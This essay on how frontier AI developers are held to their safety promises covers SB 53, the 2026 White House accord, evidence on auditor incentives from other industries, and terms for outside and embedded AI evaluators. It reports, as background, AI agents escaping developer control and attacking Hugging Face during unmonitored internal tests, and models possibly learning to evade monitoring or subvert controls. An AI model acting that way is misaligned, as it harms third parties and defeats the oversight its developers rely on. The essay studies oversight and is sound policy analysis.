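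The argument against stopping alone is weaker than it sounds. In the two-firm example, the careful firm's test still leaves the public $2bn better off, because the business the firm loses only moves to its rival. That extra business would cancel the gain only if it raised the chance of the rival's model causing a $200bn accident by at least one percentage point. This could happen in a close race against a careless rival, but a company that relies on the argument should be able to give a rough estimate of the effect.

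In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. As the Future of Life Institute observed, these statements applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped together on verifiable terms, and neither company offered to go first. In November, Anthropic delayed its pretraining on its own, months after dropping its promise to pause. A company can therefore slow down without having promised to, but nobody can count on it doing so.

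The Hugging Face attack soon tested what remained of OpenAI's pledge. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) quoted the framework's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. A model counted as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Several experts thought the models behind the attack had reached that level, but OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed with the experts but conceded that the definition required flaws "of all severity levels", which left room for dispute.

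In September OpenAI classified a model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and released it. The release was consistent with the July wording only if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then, and OpenAI itself decided what was adequate. The Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards.

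### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), the law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework covering how they assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased weights and govern their own use of their models. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days.

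All frontier developers must publish a report by the time they release a new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write for themselves and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The attorney general enforces both duties, but the maximum fine is $1m per violation. That is 0.25% of what the hypothetical firm saves by skipping the test, so a single fine would matter mainly because of the publicity.

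The company still chooses the rules. If the invented firm had promised to keep its accident risk below 1%, it could raise the limit to 2% before a release and publish the change. Customers and journalists would at least see it, which helps reputation act as a check on the firm.

SB 53's reporting duty is weak in a different way, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack did not trigger the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed its part voluntarily, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

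OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. The definition would not cover agents that broke into only OpenAI's own systems, as some did in July, although the company also asked for stronger rules on internal security.

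From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of critical incidents without naming the companies involved. Legislators will see how often things go wrong, but customers won't know which companies to trust less.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, one below Critical. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving its developer, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not seem to have put those safeguards in place, so the group argued that it had broken its framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it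 violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card it published to describe the model's tests and safeguards, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence that this model had such autonomy.

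*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the dispute, partly supports each side. It says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, which is the Midas Project's interpretation, but stated without certainty. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the framework's text did not look ambiguous to him.

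Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The results it published were also mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work.

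OpenAI also acknowledged that it monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, which fell short of its own standard for internal deployment. It thus largely conceded that it lacked the safeguards that the framework may have required. The case depends on the meaning of one passage, which OpenAI wrote but explained only when it released the model.

Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Reading safety frameworks the same way would encourage companies to write them clearly, though it might also encourage companies to promise less.

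The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex has followed. Johnston argued that the models involved in the July attack clearly had long-range autonomy, but they were later and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not settle the matter.

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September, which Forlini (2026) described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

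OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. This defence is less convincing than February's, because OpenAI did not claim the promise was ambiguous and, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but then the public cannot use them to judge a release.

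California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted mainly on the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Its front page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A state can therefore pursue broken safety promises under older laws that were not written for AI.

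The investigation also shows how much even an enforcer with legal powers depends on the company for information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, but a watchdog group without subpoena power would have had little chance of obtaining that figure.

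### The 2026 White House accord

Federal policy still relies on voluntary promises. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. President Trump, who opposes federal legislation on AI, called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

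The accord's four commitments cover controls on models, staff with the authority to oversee them, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. They had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on the deadlines in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Commitment | Deadline | What remains open |
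|---|---|---|
| Internal team to monitor model safety | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a test or a release |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what they may see and when they must finish |
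| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Who counts as independent, and what happens if the committee finds a breach |

The deadlines are an improvement on 2023. Each company must announce its roadmap, so by New Year's Day anyone can check whether it has. But the deadlines mostly cover steps like hiring an auditor, which are much easier to verify than whether the auditor has done a good job.

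No company faces a stated penalty for missing a date. The task force, the obvious body to enforce the accord, has no announced power to punish signatories. It adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

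The word "independent" matters most for the auditor and the board committee. Without missing a published deadline, a company could choose an auditor that depends on it for most of its income, limit the audit to a few documents and set no date for a report. It could then present its progress to a committee of directors recommended by its chief executive.

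## Deciding who pays the auditor: evidence from other industries

The companies that signed the White House accord will choose and pay their own external auditors, and will probably be free to replace them with ones that find fewer problems. This is how auditing usually works. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

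The invented firm shows how much pressure this can put on an auditor. Suppose a regulator would force the firm to run the $1bn test if an auditor reported that the firm had skipped it. Skipping the test leaves the firm $400m better off, so a false report could be worth up to that much to the firm, probably many times the audit fee.

The auditor has a reason to lie even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an honest report would lose it this client, while a false report would lose it every client if someone exposed it. If the auditor has *n* other clients of equal value and the chance of exposure is *q*, honesty leaves it with *n* clients, and lying leaves it with (1 − *q*)(*n* + 1) on average. Honesty therefore pays only if

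*n* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

With a 20% chance of exposure, the auditor needs more than four other clients. If only an accident could expose the lie, the chance would be 2% and the auditor would need more than 49. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an auditor that specialised in them could never have that many.

Professional ethics may keep auditors honest anyway. The best evidence on how far they bend in practice comes from factories in India.

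### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing an inaccurate report.

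Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so presumably many auditors were skipping some of the measurements.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator tested a new system on 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to it and left 240 under the old one.

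| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings on surprise visits |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks |

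The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Near the end of the second year, they also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors, which showed how honestly those auditors were reporting.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% were. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks. If plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the re-checks would have clustered there too. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the re-checks found, which suggests that they often wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

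Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant complying with the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating seems to have continued, because 39% of particulate readings under the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks at those plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

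About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. This is probably because honest audits exposed the worst polluters to the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

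The average also depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though other samples from those plants suggest the readings were genuine. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Gujarat officially adopted the reform in January 2015, according to their later research summary.

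### Why the four changes cannot be separated

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. A government that pays auditors from a central pool but still lets companies choose them therefore cannot expect Gujarat's results.

The changes probably depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the work, or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, even with re-checks. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

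Two findings suggest that accuracy pay and re-checks each helped. Reported pollution at the new-system plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after a surprise re-check at one of them. The researchers did not randomise either comparison, though, so something else may explain the results. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

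### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A change in the American bond market in the 1970s comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and borrowers with better grades pay less interest. Moody's started charging issuers (the borrowers) in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, then switched to charging issuers too.

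Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. This helps rule out market-wide changes as an explanation, since they would have affected both agencies.

Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where they expected a stronger conflict of interest.

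However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid agencies. This may be because issuers share more information with agencies they pay.

Later comparisons don't clearly favour either issuer-paid or investor-paid ratings. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Changing who pays can therefore change an auditor's reports without making them more accurate.

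The shift in bond ratings was also much milder than the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that bonds default or pay out in public, which lets investors compare the agencies' records. In Gujarat, the regulator assumed audit reports were wrong and barely reviewed them. An AI auditor's record would be hard to check against outcomes, because disasters are rare.

### When inspectors compete for customers

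Evidence from vehicle emissions tests suggests that making auditors compete can make them more lenient when the customer chooses the auditor. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and the station could also lose that driver's repair business.

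Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail on average, about one failing car in a hundred would pass instead.

Stations with many neighbours might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for more specific signs of cheating:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
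- The effect appeared in cars from model year 2000 or earlier, which were easier to pass fraudulently because the rules allowed more of their diagnostic checks to be incomplete. It almost disappeared in newer cars.
- Rivals made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around.

The study is observational, but it would be hard to explain all three patterns without some deliberate leniency. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found another sign of manipulation. When a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

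Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) analysed more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a new firm entered a market, the existing stations' overall pass rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. Their pass rate for emissions tests alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so they rejected half as many polluting cars. Local air pollution rose by about 20%.

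The biggest change came when a station gained its first local rival. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already faced some competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found almost no effect, despite other evidence of cheating there.

They recommend either letting firms bid to be the only inspector in a market or assigning each driver to a station, so that drivers can no longer reward a lenient inspector with their business. The main risk of a monopoly is poor service, but they found little sign of this. Inspections did become 26% shorter when a rival entered, though that could mean less careful testing as well as faster service.

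### Aircraft certification at Boeing

A regulator can also rely on the company's own staff. AirInsight describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft meet its requirements. These employees know the aircraft well, but they still work for Boeing.

Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. Business Jet Traveler reported a congressional finding that a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that the concerns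 did not lead to adequate design changes.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture at the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, but the Department of Transportation's nonpartisan inspector general found many of the same weaknesses. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with that process might have found nothing wrong.

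One case cannot show that delegation makes aircraft less safe on average, and the inspector general noted the FAA's historically excellent safety record. But the case does show that independent auditors would not be enough if the regulator could not understand their findings. An AI regulator may have to let a developer's staff run some tests, since they know the model best. It would then need its own experts to repeat some of those tests, and a rule that staff must report serious disagreements directly to the regulator.

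### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat re-checks relied on fixed legal limits and an agreed, fairly cheap way to measure pollution. AI has few such limits or measures. Two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about how much a model would help someone build a weapon. If a regulator paid auditors for matching a second opinion, the auditors would have a reason to give the conventional answer and leave out an unusual worry.

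However, AI models are easier to re-check than factories in one respect, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a plant's emissions change from day to day. A second team can rerun a test on that copy and compare the scores, or examine the logs to see whether the developer ran the tests it described. A regulator could therefore pay auditors for accuracy on facts like these. But an auditor paid this way might neglect the harder task of judging the overall risk, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, so the regulator should give that task to a separate team on a flat fee.

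Re-checkers should not compete for work with the auditors they check. Gujarat used engineering colleges whose certificates covered a different class of plant, so they would never audit the plants they re-checked. A government testing institute could re-check AI audits, as could a university group that takes no money from developers.

Random assignment is harder to copy in AI because few organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and some of them already work with the developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Choosing at random from two or three candidates would achieve little. But random assignment also stopped plants from choosing or dismissing their auditors, and a regulator can do that by appointing the auditor directly, even if there is only one good candidate.

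If there are several auditors, they could bid for the appointment, as inspection firms do in Chile. They would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developer. The regulator should set the fee in advance and compare bids on quality, because choosing the cheapest could bring back audits too underfunded to be done properly.

Appointments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggested terms of more than one year in fields where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, and frontier AI is such a field. A long term also gives the auditor and developer time to grow close, so the developer should have no say in whether the term is renewed.

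It is also hard to find anyone other than developers to pay for AI audits. Investors bought bond ratings because their own money was at stake, but the people a model might endanger are too scattered to buy an audit together. Developers could still fund the work without controlling it by paying a levy into a central pool. The levy would have to be compulsory because there are so few developers that the pool might collapse if one withdrew.

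An auditor's report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to a regulator that already punished the worst polluters, and it was those plants that reduced their pollution. The hypothetical firm would still skip its test if an honest audit report cost it less than $0.4bn.

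## Setting terms for outside evaluators of AI companies

Most outside evaluators of frontier developers work at the developer's invitation. Some of the best known take no fee, which removes the most obvious reason to please the developer, but it still decides whether to invite them again, what they may see and, to varying degrees, what they may publish.

### Who evaluates frontier models

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. A small group of private organisations does most of the other in-depth testing. METR and Transluce are nonprofits that assess models' abilities and behaviour. Apollo Research focuses on whether models scheme against their developers, SecureBio on biological risks and Irregular on hacking. Goodfire, a start-up, studies what happens inside a model while it works.

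*Frontier AI Auditing* found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and that companies sometimes did not name the evaluators they had used. It also found that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

Much of the rest of the money comes from philanthropy, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes as unpredictable and too small to support a large field. The plan would have frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first capital. This would stop any one company from withholding an evaluator's fee. But in Gujarat the plants lost the choice of auditor as well as control of the payment, and the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so someone outside it would have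 to decide who gets the money.

### What the company controls

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the text. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

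The developer also influences an evaluation by choosing what to share. METR counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments as reassuring. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests where the company was not running its tools for scanning models' reasoning. METR may have been right about the deployments, but it could learn about gaps in monitoring elsewhere only if OpenAI mentioned them or let METR look.

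Anthropic had a similar influence over a review of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. METR (2026) did the work unpaid and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could review and edit that draft before METR approved the final version. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

Lack of time can limit an evaluation as much as secrecy does. METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most serious risks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen. The post also quotes Apollo Research as saying that it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. That was an honest response, but it shows that a tight schedule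 can prevent an evaluator from giving an opinion even when no one censors the evaluator.

Developers have also tried to shape the terms for the whole field. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One of the principles gives companies time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly allow this for software flaws, because early publication helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when a finding bears on whether to release a model at all, since the delay could last until after the release.

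### How the hope of future access softens findings

An evaluator that takes no fee still gains from access, which makes its research possible and attracts donors and staff. Suppose an evaluator assesses the invented firm once a year and values each year's assessment at 90% of the previous year's. The firm has a 90% chance of inviting it back after a mild report and a 60% chance after a harsh one, and never returns to an evaluator it has dropped. Compared with writing mild reports every year, writing one harsh report now would lose the evaluator future access worth about 1.4 assessments at this year's value. Writing harsh reports every year would lose it about three.

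The firm need not threaten anyone for this to matter. The evaluator may simply choose a gentler word or leave a borderline finding out.

A developer can also end up with lenient reports without any evaluator softening their findings, if it renews lenient evaluators more often. Suppose half of its evaluators are strict by temperament and half are lenient, and each round it renews 60% of the strict ones and 90% of the lenient ones. After three rounds, 77% of the remaining evaluators would be lenient, though each could truthfully say that the developer had never influenced a report.

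Reputation counteracts the pressure on evaluators to write favourable reports. A company invites a respected evaluator partly because outsiders trust its reports, and they would stop trusting an evaluator that always approved. Dropping a well-known evaluator after a critical report would also attract attention. Small evaluators have less of this protection because few people would notice if a company dropped them.

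In at least one recent case, an evaluator publicly disagreed with the company that had given it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

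The public could check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers, and that concern is legitimate if secrecy slows a race. METR was free to state its main conclusions and had secured the right to say when redactions affected them, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust.

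An evaluator can reduce the pressure to please the company by agreeing several years of access in advance, so that a critical report doesn't put its access for the next one at risk. It can also insist on the right to publish any refusal of access, which makes it harder for the company to shut the evaluator out quietly.

### Four levels of assurance

Reports by outside evaluators can look alike even when one team spent two weeks with a model and another spent months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. Miles Brundage, who heads the auditing research nonprofit AVERI, wrote the paper with a large group of co-authors.

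| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a limited amount of internal information | Feasible now |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, given investment in methods and secure access |
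| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models in full, with continuous monitoring and authority to pursue any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

The proposal would start every frontier developer at AAL-1 and soon move the leading ones up to AAL-2. It counts METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

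AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are better at detecting mistakes than lies. An AAL-2 auditor who repeated a sample of the invented firm's tests might well notice that the firm had misjudged a result, but might never learn of a second, more dangerous model that the firm had hidden. A regulator can therefore use today's audits to improve on a company's judgement, but should be wary of treating them as proof that the company is honest.

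*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns against drawing conclusions about a company from only one of its systems. An auditor might find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model with more permissions. Even small changes, such as giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter, can make a recent audit misleading. The paper proposes attaching conditions to each conclusion and automatically withdrawing the conclusion when those conditions no longer hold.

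To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties, and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for favourable terms. Staff would have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving between auditor and developer. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation. Government would approve its standards.

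The proposal is less definite about how to fund audits, saying only that someone should urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the practical difficulties well but whose employers would gain work if auditing became more common. The paper notes that listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

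### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model from outside reveals little about how the developer uses it internally. In its June evaluation, METR pointed out that later models might seem to misbehave less only because they had learned to evade monitoring, and that no one could rule this out without deep access to the company's systems.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposed putting evaluators inside the company, usually at its offices, with access like that of employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. METR ran the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the second, the six-day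 investigation at OpenAI that summer, investigators could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommended that assessments cover at least three areas: how well a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). They also recommended these terms:

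- Assessments run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents.
- Evaluators get the information they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.
- Evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and companies may redact only narrowly defined secrets.
- A named senior employee answers for the company's response, and unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body.
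- The company publishes which recommendations it will adopt and how.

Evaluators who work on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, so Charnock and colleagues suggested supervising them, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. After months in the same office, evaluators and company staff may also become friends or future colleagues, which may make it harder for the evaluators to write a damaging report. Rotating evaluators would help, though a newcomer would know less about the company.

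### What OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to

In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to ongoing embedded evaluators. Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and presented the programme as part of meeting its White House commitments.

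| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training through rewards) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
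| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to game a test's score | Six weeks on site from early December; unpaid |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

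The limits on conversations matter because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Few employees are likely to volunteer a concern under that rule after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, one of whom said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

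Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an awkward fact. As a partial remedy, Apollo's terms let it report a refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot.

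Transluce's contract has a larger gap, because its staff can't publish results about any model that OpenAI uses only internally, though they will see at least one. The Hugging Face attack came from internal tests, so the restriction covers the setting in which OpenAI has already lost control of its agents. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. This gives directors information that executives have not filtered, which the board lacked before July.

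Goodfire's arrangement is the hardest to call an independent assessment. Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work for OpenAI, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5bn before Goodfire turned it down. Helping OpenAI interpret its models may still make them safer, but it shouldn't be counted as outside scrutiny of OpenAI.

Anthropic had not matched this list of assessors by mid-November, but METR's October assessment gave an early indication of its terms. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. It kept the right to redact anything non-public, but let METR disclose that it had made redactions. Neither company's terms prevent the evaluator from telling readers that something important is missing.

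### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms so that a developer can't choose whoever asks for the least. Twelve research organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a standard called AEF-1. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

AEF-1 works mainly through disclosure. Its main terms include these:

- The developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
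- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it.
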